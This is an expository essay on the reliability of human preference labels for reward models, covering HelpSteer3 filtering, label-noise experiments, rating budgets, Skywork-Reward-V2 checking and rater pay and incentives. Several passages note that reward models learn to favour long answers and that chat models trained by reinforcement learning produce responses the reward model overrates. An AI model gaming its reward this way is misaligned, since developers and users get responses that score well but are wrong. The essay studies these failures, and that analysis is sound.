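HelpSteer3-Preference, released in 2025, applies the same method on a larger scale. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part, and three to five of them independently judged each pair. Wang and colleagues removed any pair in which a rater had called both responses invalid. They then kept the three closest ratings for each pair and dropped pairs where those three spanned more than two points. The remaining 40,476 pairs have a weighted kappa of 0.890.

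Wang and colleagues attribute the agreement to strict recruitment and quality control as well as filtering. Raters of science questions needed a relevant degree, for example, and raters of code needed experience as software engineers. These requirements may well have improved the labels. But similar filtering had already raised the kappa for HelpSteer2's preferences from 0.489 to 0.843, so a kappa of 0.890 after filtering is weak evidence of how often the new specialists agreed before it.

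The filter also affects what other researchers find in the released data. In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) tested whether strong preferences are more reproducible than weak ones. They set aside one rater's judgment of a pair and, where the remaining raters favoured the same response, checked whether the missing rater did too. The missing rater agreed 96.35% of the time when the other raters' average preference strength was between 1 and 1.5, and 100% of the time when it was above 1.5, across 3,929 judgments in that higher range.

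The filter guarantees the 100% figure. If the other two raters both chose 2, someone who preferred the opposite response would have chosen −1 or lower, at least three points away, so NVIDIA would already have removed the pair. A pair with a dissenting rater stays in the dataset only if the other two both chose 1 and the dissenter chose −1. Khorasani and colleagues caution that their result doesn't imply universal agreement. It also doesn't show that strong preferences are more reproducible, because the filter removed the pairs that could have been evidence against that idea.

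HelpSteer3 also shows that raters at different vendors can use the same scale differently. Scale AI supplied the raters for general, science and code prompts, and a company called Translated supplied those for prompts in 13 languages other than English. The combined ratings from Scale AI were most often near −2 or 2, while those from Translated clustered around 0.

Wang and colleagues offer two possible explanations, though neither fits all the data. Scale AI may have trained its raters to give firmer judgments, or the multilingual prompts may have been easier, so the responses differed less. Those prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ended in April 2023, while the general and science prompts came from the newer WildChat.

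| Data | Vendor | Source of prompts | Most common combined ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Scale AI | Mostly ShareGPT | Near 0 |
| HelpSteer3, general and science | Scale AI | WildChat | Near −2 and 2 |
| HelpSteer3, code | Scale AI | ShareGPT | Near −2 and 2 |
| HelpSteer3, multilingual | Translated | ShareGPT | Near 0 |

The code ratings resemble Scale AI's other ratings despite the older prompts, which points to the vendor as the cause. But in HelpSteer2-Preference, Scale AI's raters mostly chose mild ratings. The vendor may have changed its training between the two projects, or code may produce clearer winners. Having both vendors rate the same pairs would separate the effect of the raters' habits from that of the material.

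These habits affect kappa. The multilingual ratings have the lowest value, 0.857, compared with 0.896 for the general ones, but they also have a smaller standard deviation (1.70 against 2.04), which lowers the gap expected by chance. These figures imply that the average squared gap between raters was about 0.83 on the multilingual pairs and 0.87 on the general ones. Translated's raters therefore seem to have differed from one another by no more than Scale AI's did, and their kappa was lower because they used less of the scale.

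Rating habits also affect training. NVIDIA multiplied the loss on each pair by the strength of the preference, so a pair rated 2 counts as much as two pairs rated 1. A vendor whose raters give stronger ratings has more influence on the reward model, even if their preferences are no stronger than other raters'.

The reward model trained on the subsets with higher agreement, as measured by kappa, was much more easily misled by a long wrong answer. Wang and colleagues tested this on RM-Bench, in which the wrong response contains a planted error. When both responses were short, the model trained on those subsets (general, science and code) chose the right one 84.6% of the time, and a model trained on the multilingual subset did so 84.7% of the time. When the wrong response was longer, the first model's accuracy fell to 59.8% and the second's to 78.3%. Languages, prompts and vendors also differ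 between the two sets of training data, so the raters may not be the cause.

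## Effects on trained models, and the choice between more ratings and more examples

Developers pay for more reliable labels hoping to get a better model. Researchers can test whether this works by training separate models on the same prompts and responses, with only the labels changed.

### What wrong labels do to a reward model

Wu ran this test on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's early preference data, by reversing a random share of the labels, from none to half. Wu then trained two small reward models on each version, one built on DeBERTa and one on the larger Gemma-2-2B. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The average gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses was more sensitive. Reversing 16% of the labels halved it for DeBERTa, and reversing 33% halved it for Gemma.

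The standard loss function helps explain why accuracy held up better than the gap. Suppose 90% of raters would prefer response A. Training then moves the gap between the two scores towards 2.2, where the model gives A a 90% chance of being preferred. If 10% of the labels are reversed at random, the share favouring A falls to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the gap falls to 1.5. With 30% reversed, the gap falls to 0.66. The model still ranks A first in both cases, so with enough data, random errors lower its confidence long before they change its ranking.

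Real datasets are finite, and some of their pairs are close. With 10% of the labels reversed, Wu's reward model changed its preference on 11% of pairs. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, so nearly as many pairs must have changed from wrong to right as from right to wrong. A developer who monitored only accuracy would probably miss these changes. Wu also found that noisier labels made the model rely more on length. The correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with half of them reversed, although random reversals don't favour long answers. The original labels also contain errors, so these results show the effect of adding noise to already noisy data.

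*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), which trains reward models on graded ratings, compares the effects of random errors and a systematic shift in the ratings. Accuracy on RewardBench fell from 84.3% with the original labels to 80.4% when a quarter of them were random, 75.7% when half were, and 53.2%, close to guessing, when all were. A random label is sometimes right by chance, so making half the labels random does less damage than reversing half of them. The systematic shift hardly changed accuracy, which stayed between 64.7% and 67.3% on RM-Bench.

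Shared bias can still do harm despite that stability. If raters shift every rating in the same direction regardless of what the responses contain, the model learns little that would change how it ranks them. But if raters prefer longer responses, the model can learn to reward length. Suppose 20% of the labels in a dataset are wrong. If the errors are random, training on more pairs helps the model learn the correct preferences despite them. If the errors all fall on pairs where the worse response is longer, more pairs strengthen the model's tendency to reward length.

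Experiments with random reversals therefore probably understate the harm from real errors that occur at the same rate. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that disagreement in preference data is concentrated on complex or ambiguous prompts, and that reinforcement learning amplifies a reward model's errors because the chat model learns to produce the responses that the reward model overrates.

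*RLTHF* (2025) tested whether changing labels that seemed wrong would improve a chat model. The researchers used a reward model to find the human labels that conflicted most with its scores, selecting 25% of those in HH-RLHF and 20% of those in TL;DR, a set of Reddit summaries. They reversed these labels and used DPO to train one model on the original data and another on the changed data. Both improved on the starting model, but the one trained on the changed data improved more on both datasets. This suggests the reversals corrected more labels than they spoiled. Another possible reason is that labels matching a reward model's scores are more consistent and so easier to learn from, whether or not they are right.

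None of these experiments varied the number of human raters. NVIDIA came closer when it compared filtered and unfiltered HelpSteer2 preferences, and the difference was about a point. The gap between its HelpSteer and HelpSteer2 reward models was much larger, at 22.7 points on RewardBench, but it shrinks when the training method is the same. *Skywork-Reward-V2*, which trained on a version of HelpSteer converted to pairs, reported a gap of 4.9 points.

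### A simple model of the budget

A developer with a fixed budget can buy several ratings of each pair or one rating each of more pairs. A simplified model puts the value of a dataset at:

value = N (2p − 1)²

N is the number of labelled pairs and p is the probability that a label is right. If p is 0.7, a hundred labels contain about 70 right and 30 wrong, a surplus of 40, or 0.4 per label, which is 2p − 1. The surplus grows in proportion to N, while the random variation around it grows only with the square root of N. The formula squares the ratio of the surplus to this variation, leaving out a factor that depends on how much a single label varies. An error-free label counts as one, and a label chosen by coin toss counts as zero.

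Suppose the developer has a budget of 3,000 units, a rating costs one unit, and raters are right 70% of the time. If new pairs are free, rating 3,000 pairs once each produces a dataset worth 3,000 × 0.4² = 480. Rating 1,000 pairs three times each raises the accuracy of the majority label to 78.4%, but the dataset is worth only 1,000 × 0.568², or about 323.

If each pair costs two units to produce, the order reverses. A pair with one rating now costs three units, so the developer gets 1,000 pairs, worth 160. A pair with three ratings costs five units, so the developer gets 600, worth about 194.

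| Plan for 3,000 units | Value if pairs are free | Value if each pair costs 2 units |
|---|---|---|
| One rating per pair | 480 | 160 |
| Majority of three | 323 | 194 |
| Majority of five | 272 | 195 |
| Majority of three, with errors correlated at 0.3 | 215 | 129 |

With free pairs, a majority of three can never win in this model. It multiplies 2p − 1 by 1 + 2p(1 − p), which is at most 1.5, so each label becomes at most 2.25 times as valuable but costs three times as much. The price of a pair at which three ratings become the better choice depends on how accurate the raters are:

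| Accuracy of each rater | Three ratings are better if a pair costs more than |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.7 ratings |
| 70% | 1.0 ratings |
| 80% | 1.7 ratings |
| 90% | 4.1 ratings |

For ordinary chat data, a model can write both responses in a pair for a tiny fraction of what it costs to have a person read them. But a pair may cost several times as much as a rating if raters first have to hold a conversation with the model, or if a specialist has to write the prompt.

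The model assumes that raters are equally accurate and make random, independent errors, that all pairs are equally hard and informative, and that there are no ties. If raters' errors have a correlation of 0.3, a majority vote of three raters is right only about 73.2% of the time under the assumptions in *Unanimously Bullish*. A pair would then have to cost nearly five times as much as a rating before three ratings per pair were the better choice. The model also assumes that each new pair is as useful as the last, which stops being true once a dataset covers its subject well.

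### Experiments on repeated labels

That last assumption explains some of the results of Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*. They took 12 datasets with known answers, simulated labellers of a chosen accuracy, and trained decision trees, a simple kind of classifier, on the noisy labels. On a mushroom dataset, they compared adding labels to a fixed set of examples with buying new examples that had one label each and cost nothing beyond that label. Repeated labels gave the better classifier when labellers were right 60% of the time and the fixed set had 100 examples, but new examples did better when labellers were right 80% of the time and the set had 50.

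The formula would favour new examples in both cases. However, a hundred correctly labelled mushrooms are already enough to train a fairly good classifier, so correcting their labels helped more than adding further noisy examples. Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022), in *Quantity vs Quality*, found a similar pattern with images of handwritten digits, where relabelling old examples helped more when the labels were noisier. They suggest starting with few labels per example and increasing the number as training goes on.

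Sheng and colleagues also tested a case where each example cost as much as three labels and labellers were right 60% of the time. Buying five labels per example beat buying one on 11 of 12 datasets and tied on the other. Here the formula gives the right direction, with five labels worth about 1.7 times as much as one per unit of money. Training on all five labels, weighted by how they split, did at least as well as training on the majority label. When labellers were right 80% of the time, keeping the split no longer helped.

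Evidence from language models gives more support to single labels. *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) cites a 2021 study by Chen, Yu and Bowman, which found that with realistic errors, fine-tuned language models learned more from additional examples than from repeated labels. Other work it cites suggests that if a developer already has several labels per example, training on each label separately can be better than combining them, especially when raters often disagree. A majority vote is safer when the model fits the data poorly. None of these results settles the question for preference data, because Sheng and colleagues simulated independent errors on every example, whereas human raters tend to be misled by the same responses.

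### Why test sets may need more raters

Random errors partly cancel in training, but in a test set they directly affect the reported score. Suppose reward model A is right on 90% of pairs and reward model B on 85%. If the test labels are right 70% of the time and the errors are random, A scores 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66% and B scores 64%. If each label is instead the majority vote of five such raters, the scores rise to about 77% and 74%. A scores higher on both tests, but both tests understate the models' accuracy.

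If a developer only wants to know which model is better, one rating per item is still the best use of the budget. Dorner and Hardt prove this for two classifiers that choose between two labels, when the budget is large enough. They also checked nearly five billion combinations of settings with smaller budgets and found no exceptions. Part of their argument uses the same algebra as the budget model, including the limit of 1.5 on what a majority of three can add. They advise buying several labels per item if the exact accuracy matters, if unlabelled items are expensive, or if label errors tend to favour the worse model.

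Preference data may well have errors that favour the worse model. Suppose two reward models disagree on 100 pairs, and the better one is right on 60 of them. In those 60, the worse answer is long and has a mistake that is easy to miss, so raters are right only 70% of the time. On the other 40, the right answer is obvious and raters are right 95% of the time. With single ratings, the better model gets credit for 60 × 0.7 + 40 × 0.05 = 44 pairs and the worse model for 56. A larger test set would only make the wrong conclusion look more certain. With a majority of five raters, the models are almost level, and with a majority of nine, the better one leads by 54 to 46. But if the long answers misled raters so often that each was right less than half the time on the 60 pairs, adding raters would increase the worse model's lead.

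A test also needs more raters when it measures how well a model reflects the range of human opinion. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) simulated ratings based on datasets of offensive comments, unsafe chatbot conversations and tweets about work. One simulated model answered as people would, and the other's answers were partly noise. For each way of comparing the models, the table gives the smallest total number of ratings at which a statistical test could tell them apart, and the number of ratings per item that worked best with that total.

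| Dataset | Comparing majority answers | Comparing all the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 2,500 ratings, 1 per item | 1,000 ratings, 120 per item |
| DICES | 1,000 ratings, 1 per item | 500 ratings, 80 per item |
| D3code | 2,500 ratings, 2 per item | 1,000 ratings, 140 per item |
| Jobs, question 1 | 250 ratings, 1 per item | 250 ratings, 40 per item |
| Jobs, question 3 | 500 ratings, 100 per item | 250 ratings, 240 per item |

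In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) conclude from this work that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few, and that testing the full range of opinion often requires more than ten. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) also found that collecting as many as 100 ratings per item can make results more reproducible at a fixed budget.

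A real test shouldn't rely on these exact numbers. A thousand ratings at 120 per item cover only about eight comments, and 250 ratings at 240 per item cover a single tweet. One tweet is enough in the simulation because the model fitted to that dataset treats all the tweets as nearly alike. Each simulated AI model also gave as many answers per item as there were human ratings, so some of the benefit of more ratings may have come from measuring the models better. When Pandita and colleagues looked for the narrowest confidence interval instead of the clearest statistical test, the best number of ratings per item for comparing all the answers fell to between 1 and 8. They haven't checked their results with newly collected ratings.

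Two 2026 papers differ on whether to favor more ratings per item or more items. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* finds that tests need larger budgets once they account for the relationship between one person's ratings of different items, and that more ratings per item are an efficient way to spend those budgets. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* uses three datasets of emotion labels to measure how well a few votes predict the votes of a whole panel. On the IEMOCAP dataset, the first additional vote reduced the prediction error by 0.583 units and the next by only 0.221. Spreading the budget over more items beat concentrating it on fewer in all 15 comparisons, and 14 of the differences were statistically significant. A benchmark maker who wants broad coverage should therefore be wary of collecting dozens of ratings per item, even if the votes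 themselves are of interest.

### Buying extra ratings only where they help

A developer can vary the number of ratings per pair. The simplest way is to pay for a third rating only if the first two differ. This gives the same labels as taking the majority of three ratings, but with raters who are right 70% of the time, it takes an average of 2.42 ratings per pair instead of 3.

In the budget model, getting a third rating only when the first two raters differ raises the value of 3,000 units from 194 to 219 if each pair costs two units. If pairs are free, it raises the value from 323 to 400, still below the 480 from single ratings. Discarding the pairs on which the two raters differ gives 207 if each pair costs two units and 414 if pairs are free. Dorner and Hardt note that such rules could make repeated labels more competitive, but their proof doesn't cover these rules.

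Sheng and colleagues first tried adding labels to the examples whose existing labels were most mixed, but in the long run this did worse than giving every example the same number. When labellers are right 60% of the time, a split of 600 votes to 400 is very mixed, yet the majority is almost certainly right. The rule kept adding labels to such examples and never returned to those with three matching labels, even though some of those labels were wrong.

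They then estimated the chance that the majority was wrong, assuming that every level of support for a label was equally likely before any votes. That chance is 6% after a vote of three to none, 31% after two to one, and practically zero after 600 to 400. A second method ignored the votes and chose examples on which the classifier was uncertain, and a third combined the two scores. Every example began with three labels, from labellers who were right 60% of the time. The table shows the classifier's accuracy, averaged over the 12 datasets and over the whole course of labelling.

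| How extra labels were allocated | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Equally | 73.7% |
| By uncertainty in the votes | 76.4% |
| By uncertainty in the classifier | 78.8% |
| By both | 79.5% |

The classifier's uncertainty is useful because it reflects what the classifier learned from other examples. If three raters all chose the longer answer to the pasta question, their agreement would give no reason to recheck it, but a reward model trained on many correct labels might make an uncertain prediction for the pair. *RLTHF* uses a reward model in this way to choose which pairs people should label. A reward model that had learned to prefer longer answers would not help find such errors.

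If raters are evenly divided on a matter of taste, such as which necklace answer is better, the votes never become decisive, and a developer using an automatic rule could keep buying ratings indefinitely. A limit on ratings per pair prevents this. The developer can also stop once it is clear that the raters are divided, and keep the vote shares.

*Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) tests a method that stops collecting labels for an image once the estimated confidence in its label passes a threshold. In simulations with ten labellers and a budget of 15,000 labels, a majority vote with five labels per image covered 3,000 images. Stopping early covered about 50% more images when the labellers were fairly accurate, which works out to a third fewer labels per image, and about 23% more when they were less reliable.

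*ACT as Human* (2025) reduces human work by having a language model label all the data and a critic model flag doubtful labels for people to check. A perfect critic would flag all the incorrect labels and no others, so if the first labels were 80% accurate, people would check 20% of them. Real critics miss some errors, and models trained on the resulting data did slightly worse on all six datasets. Letting people check up to another 10% of the labels, for a total of at most 30% in this example, nearly closed the gap on four datasets and narrowed it on the other two. The method depends on the critic and the labelling model making different mistakes.

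To evaluate a model rather than train one, a developer can also buy cheap ratings for every item and expensive ratings for a random share of them. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) derives the best share from the relative prices and how much the cheap ratings tend to differ from the expensive ones.

### Skywork-Reward-V2

*Skywork-Reward-V2* applies selective checking on a much larger scale. It collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources, most of them with text written by language models, and kept 26 million for training. People fully verified fewer than 500,000 of them, under 2% of the training data.

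Human checking took place in the first stage, which had eight rounds. In each round:

1. People verified some pairs to produce gold labels. They could use search engines and language models, and had to search when a label depended on a fact, but they made the final decision themselves.
2. A reward model learned from the silver labels, which language models had produced, and the researchers tested it on the gold ones.
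3. The system looked for unverified pairs similar to the gold pairs on which the reward model did badly. It retrieved eight for each pair the model got wrong and fewer for those it got right, down to one if the model was very confident.
4. Several language models labelled the retrieved pairs. Their instructions included similar gold pairs as examples, and the system combined their answers.

The second stage was automated. The system kept a pair if its existing label matched the prediction of the best reward model from the first stage, and otherwise left the decision to the language models. It used another reward model, trained only on gold labels, as a further check. In an experimental version, the researchers reversed the labels of discarded pairs and added those pairs to the training data.

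Fewer than 20 trained annotators worked for about nine months and produced 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week, or roughly 100,000 in total. Each annotation cost between $0.10 and $0.70. In their budget example, the researchers price a human label at $0.50 and a label from a language model with human examples at $0.05.

To measure the human contribution, the researchers repeated the first stage with no new human labels or examples, using a reward model and language models to filter the data. The table shows the average benchmark scores of the resulting reward models.

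| Training data | At the start | After one round | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 70.0 | 70.5 | 72.2 |
| Without human guidance, rejected pairs dropped | 71.0 | 71.5 | 74.2 |
| Without human guidance, rejected pairs reversed | 70.5 | 71.0 | 74.5 |
| With human guidance, rejected pairs dropped | 71.0 | 74.0 | 79.0 |
| With human guidance, rejected pairs reversed | 73.0 | 77.0 | 83.0 |

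The researchers emphasise the final gap of 8 to 9 points, but the gap is 4.8 points when both versions drop the rejected pairs. Human guidance also seems to have made reversing labels worthwhile. In a separate check of the second stage, people agreed with 92% of the reversals made by the two human-guided reward models, but with only 60% of those made by a pair of older reward models. The comparison may understate the human contribution, because the version without guidance reused the best reward model from each round, which the researchers had chosen by its accuracy on gold labels.

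Chat models trained with the new reward model also scored higher. After reinforcement learning, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 40.9 on four benchmarks with the new 8-billion-parameter reward model and 31.6 with the previous Skywork reward model of the same size. For Qwen2.5-7B, the averages were 52.3 and 45.9. The new reward model was also trained on far more data, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of better labels.

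A smaller experiment looked at what the annotators needed to produce useful labels. The same people labelled three similar sets of pairs under different conditions, and the researchers measured how much each set improved a reward model with a starting score of 71.0.

| What annotators had | Score after training | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and two responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also a description of the task and what a good answer needs | 72.1 | 1.1 |
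| Also search engines, language models and the full checking rules | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Before any checking, reward models trained on the three sets differed by up to 0.6 points, so the gain of 0.4 could come from the choice of pairs, and people who only read the two responses, as raters in many projects do, may have added nothing. Most of the benefit came when annotators could look things up, which is also how the reviewer caught the wrong boiling point in the pasta answer. The experiment varied what each annotator could consult but kept the number of people judging each pair the same, so it supports spending money on better checks but doesn't show whether a second or third opinion would have helped.

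## Pay, effort and AI use among raters and reviewers

Raters and reviewers often lose money when they take the time to look things up. A review removes errors only if the reviewer reads the responses closely enough to notice them. The reviewer in the earlier example, who corrected 60% of the wrong labels, lowered the error rate from 20% to 12%. If the same reviewer reads a quarter of the pairs and approves the rest unread, the error rate falls only to 18%, even though every label is recorded as reviewed.

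### What careful review costs the reviewer

Suppose a vendor pays $1.25 for each reviewed pair. If reviewing a pair carefully takes five minutes and approving it at a glance takes one, a careful reviewer earns $15 an hour and a hasty one earns $75. At $15 an hour, the four minutes saved on each pair are worth $1.

The vendor could have experts recheck some of the pairs and deduct money from the reviewer for each label that is still wrong. Suppose they recheck 10% of the pairs and deduct $5 per wrong label. If 20% of the labels were wrong to begin with, the careful reviewer leaves 12% wrong and the hasty one leaves 20%. The hasty reviewer then loses on average only 4 cents more per pair (0.10 × 0.08 × $5), and the deduction would have to exceed $125 to outweigh the $1. If 5% of the labels were wrong to begin with, the careful reviewer loses more than the hasty one, because careful review then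 spoils more labels than it corrects.

Planted errors separate the two reviewers much better. The hasty reviewer misses all of them and the careful one misses 40%. If planted errors make up 10% of the queue, a deduction of about $17 for each one missed is enough to cancel the gain from hurrying.

A reviewer who rejects a label usually has to explain why, and the rater may dispute the decision, but nobody disputes an approval. If the vendor also counts overturned rejections against reviewers, it is safer for them to approve any label they are unsure about. Paying reviewers for each error they find creates the opposite incentive, because they can earn more by objecting to good labels.

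### How pay for agreement changes the answers

A vendor without an answer key can score raters by how often they agree with one another. HelpSteer2's vendor, for example, removed the annotations of raters who often disagreed with others. A rater who knows about such a rule has a reason to guess what the others will choose.

Ruth knows that the long answer to the pasta question gives the wrong boiling point. If she expects 70% of the other raters to prefer it anyway, she has a 70% chance of matching another rater by choosing it and a 30% chance by choosing the correct answer.

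The same thing happens over a whole dataset. In an earlier example, raters were right 80% of the time on four-fifths of the pairs but only 30% of the time on the rest, where a long answer hid an error. Suppose an expert who always recognises the better response joins them and earns a bonus for matching the majority of five other raters. She matches on 78.6% of the pairs if she reports what she finds, but on 92.1% if she deliberately gives the wrong answer on the misleading ones.

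If every rater who spots a hidden error learns to do this, the share of correct ratings falls from 70% to 64%, but agreement between two raters rises from 66% to 74%, so anyone who looked only at agreement would think the bonus had worked.

*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites several payment rules, designed by economists, that compare raters' answers. One possible correction to a bonus for agreement is to subtract the agreement expected by chance, as kappa does. This removes the reward for always choosing response A, but not for always choosing the longer response, because raters who do that switch between A and B on the same pairs and so still agree more often than chance predicts. On the necklace pair, where neither choice is an error, a bonus for agreement would pay raters in the minority less for answering honestly.

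### Tiers, timers and pay at the vendors

GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary, supplied generalist raters and "super raters" for Google's AI products. According to *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise*, a 2025 Outlook Business article summarising a WIRED investigation, the teams included writers and teachers, who reviewed, edited and rewrote the output of the Gemini chatbot and of AI Overviews, the summaries in Google's search results. Super raters employed directly earned $28 to $32 an hour, while later recruits who came through other contractors earned $18 to $22. Generalists reportedly earned less still, although their tasks were becoming more complex.

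Workers also described strict timers of about five minutes per task, according to Particle News's summary of the same investigation. At 240 words a minute, reading two 400-word responses takes three minutes and 20 seconds, which leaves 100 seconds to understand the prompt, check a fact and record a judgment. Some earlier limits were tighter. Raters had as little as three minutes to audit an answer, according to documents that Bloomberg obtained in 2023 and OSNews quoted, which is too short to read such a pair at that speed. In the Skywork experiment, most of the benefit came from letting annotators look things up, which a short timer prevents.

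Google replied that these people worked for GlobalLogic or its subcontractors, and that those firms were responsible for their working conditions. This arrangement separates the company that wants accurate labels from the one that sets the time limits for the work.

A wider survey found similar complaints. AWU-CWA, a union of Alphabet workers, and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15 of them for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, published in September 2025. More than half of the workers who had an estimated time for each task felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. 87% of respondents said they regularly received tasks they had not been adequately trained to do.

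The median wage was $15 an hour for a median of 29 paid hours a week. 26% of respondents spent more than eight additional hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid when no tasks were available. Adding eight unpaid hours to a 29-hour paid week lowers the effective wage from $15 to $11.76 an hour. Unpaid waiting gives workers good reason to complete as many tasks as possible before they run out.

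All these figures are self-reported. The organisers tested the survey on union members, then shared it through social media and worker networks, so people with grievances may have been more likely to answer. Respondents worked for 28 vendors, and many did work other than comparing AI responses. The survey shows that time pressure and poor training exist in this industry, but not how common they are among preference raters, and it didn't measure label accuracy.

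Raters may also hesitate to report that a guideline or a timer is causing bad labels. Levario, a task lead on a team of super raters, told Fortune (2025) that GlobalLogic introduced a policy on "social spaces" after he circulated a union survey about pay and working conditions. He said workers who push for better conditions are "intimidated or fired".

### OpenAI's chat raters

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), published by the news site 404 Media in September 2026 and based partly on leaked documents, describes a large rating operation at OpenAI. Hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations. They first read the user's prompt, then summarise what they think the user wants, and finally rate and critique a set of responses. The summary is useful because it would show staff when two raters disagree only because they understood the request differently. Contractors also have to escalate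 tasks that contain personal information or raise safety concerns, so escalation here depends on the conversation's content rather than on disagreement between raters.

In response to that story, OpenAI said it runs conversations through a model that removes personal information before contractors see them, but acknowledged that sensitive details can still get through.

*People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) appeared eight days later. Cox had obtained more documents, one of which indicated that some projects involve more than 10,000 contractors. Another contained instructions for reviewers, whose duties include catching contractors who use AI. Reviewers may not use AI themselves, even for grammar or translation, and may not use AI detectors, which the document calls "not reliable". They look for signs such as repetitive words, heavy use of the em dash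 and very fast work, and judge the overall pattern.

The evidence for the firings comes mainly from workers. Cox interviewed three contractors, and two said people had lost their jobs for using AI. One admitted using it and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work. Another said "tons" of people had been caught in a group of thousands, which suggests the problem is familiar but is too vague to give a rate. Mercor, a vendor that employed two of the three, said its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so.

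Low pay may be part of the explanation but probably isn't all of it. International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026) reports pay of more than $50 an hour for some of the chat-rating assignments, over three times the median in the union's survey. The contractor who shared the letter told Cox they needed "a little boost" and found no joy in the work.

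The rules on catching AI use forbid reviewers to tell contractors why they suspect them, because that would help people hide it. This makes it hard for wrongly flagged contractors to appeal. Suppose 100 of 1,000 contractors use AI, and reviewers flag 70 of them along with 5% of the honest ones. Of the 115 flagged contractors, 45, or 39%, did nothing wrong. Signs of AI writing, such as em dashes, are also of little use when a contractor submits only a preference rating. The only clue left is speed, which a contractor can disguise by waiting before submitting.

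A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they either chose responses at random or deliberately chose the worst. Deliberately choosing the worse response does more damage than guessing. With two responses, a guess is right half the time, but someone who can recognise the better response 70% of the time and then picks the other is right only 30% of the time. However, a consistent saboteur is easier to deal with than a careless rater, because Dawid-Skene estimation can detect that the saboteur's answers are usually backwards.

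### Higher agreement from fewer opinions

AI use by raters can make a dataset look more reliable. Suppose people are right 70% of the time on their own, and an AI model is right 75% of the time and gives everyone who consults it the same answer. Suppose also that people's errors are independent of one another and of the model's. The table shows what happens as more raters submit the model's answer as their own.

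| Share of ratings copied from the model | Each rating is right | Two raters agree | Majority of five is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 58% | 83.7% |
| 40% | 72% | 66% | 80.5% |
| 80% | 74% | 86% | 75.4% |
| All | 75% | 100% | 75.0% |

Individual ratings get slightly better and raters agree much more often, but the combined label gets worse because the developer is collecting the same opinion several times.

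A more accurate model would change the last column. If the model were right 90% of the time, five ratings copied from it would be more accurate than five independent human ratings. But the developer could have bought the same label directly from the model for a few cents and known its source. And when a contractor asks ChatGPT which of two ChatGPT responses is better, OpenAI receives ChatGPT's rating of its own responses, labelled as human judgment.

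Unlike hidden use, open use of AI under written rules, as in the Skywork project, is something the developer knows about and can allow for.

There are few reliable estimates of how many raters secretly use AI. In 2023, researchers at the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne asked 44 Mechanical Turk workers to summarise medical abstracts. *Generated Data Fouls Human Datasets* explains that the researchers looked for AI use with a trained classifier and by recording keystrokes. They estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used it. However, writing a summary takes much more effort than choosing between two responses, and AI tools have improved and spread a great deal since then.

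### Golden questions and bonuses

The control items that staff hide among real pairs are also called golden questions. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) studies pay that depends on them. In its model, a company can't see a rater's effort, only the answers to n golden questions. It pays a base wage, plus a bonus if the rater's estimated effort passes a test.

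One version of the model assumes that the rater reads a share θ of the pairs carefully and picks at random on the rest. If careful readers always get the golden questions right, the rater's expected score is:

share right = θ + (1 − θ) / 2

Someone who reads 80% of the pairs will therefore get about 90% of the golden questions right.

Asking more golden questions can let raters do less work without a greater risk of failing, unless the company also raises the pass mark. If a rater's effort never changed, the risk of a wrong decision would shrink exponentially as the number of golden questions grew, but raters can adjust to the test. Suppose the pass mark is 85%. With 20 golden questions, a rater who reads 90% of the pairs has a 98% chance of passing. With 200, luck matters less, and a rater who reads only 80% of the pairs has about a 99% chance.

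Liu, Cai and colleagues prove that this response makes extra questions much less useful. Even if the company sets the pass mark and wages to keep effort at the level it wants, the variance of the test result shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of questions. Going from 25 questions to 100 divides the variance by about 2.4. The company's loss, compared with what it could achieve if it observed effort directly, shrinks at the same rate.

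Liu, Wang and colleagues compare this all-or-nothing bonus with one that rises in proportion to the rater's measured quality. With the proportional bonus, the company's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of checks, so going from 25 checks to 100 divides the loss by four. They prove that no other payment rule achieves a faster rate. The proportional bonus rewards every improvement, whereas a pass mark gives raters little reason to exceed it. An earlier analysis favoured the all-or-nothing bonus, but it assumed that people could choose only from a few fixed levels of effort, so they couldn't cut back slightly.

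These results describe how fast the loss shrinks as the number of checks grows large, so they don't show which bonus is cheaper with 20 checks. The models also cover only raters who weigh money against effort, not someone who sabotages the data on purpose.

Liu, Cai and colleagues also tested a way of choosing the test questions. They had a reward model score many pairs of responses and picked the pairs for which it predicted people's preference with the most certainty. On most of six human preference datasets, the model's prediction matched the human label for more than 90% of the pairs in the most certain tenth. They also ran an experiment with 90 raters on Prolific, a site for recruiting research participants. Some of the test questions were pairs chosen this way, and others contained an explicit instruction such as "Please select the first option".

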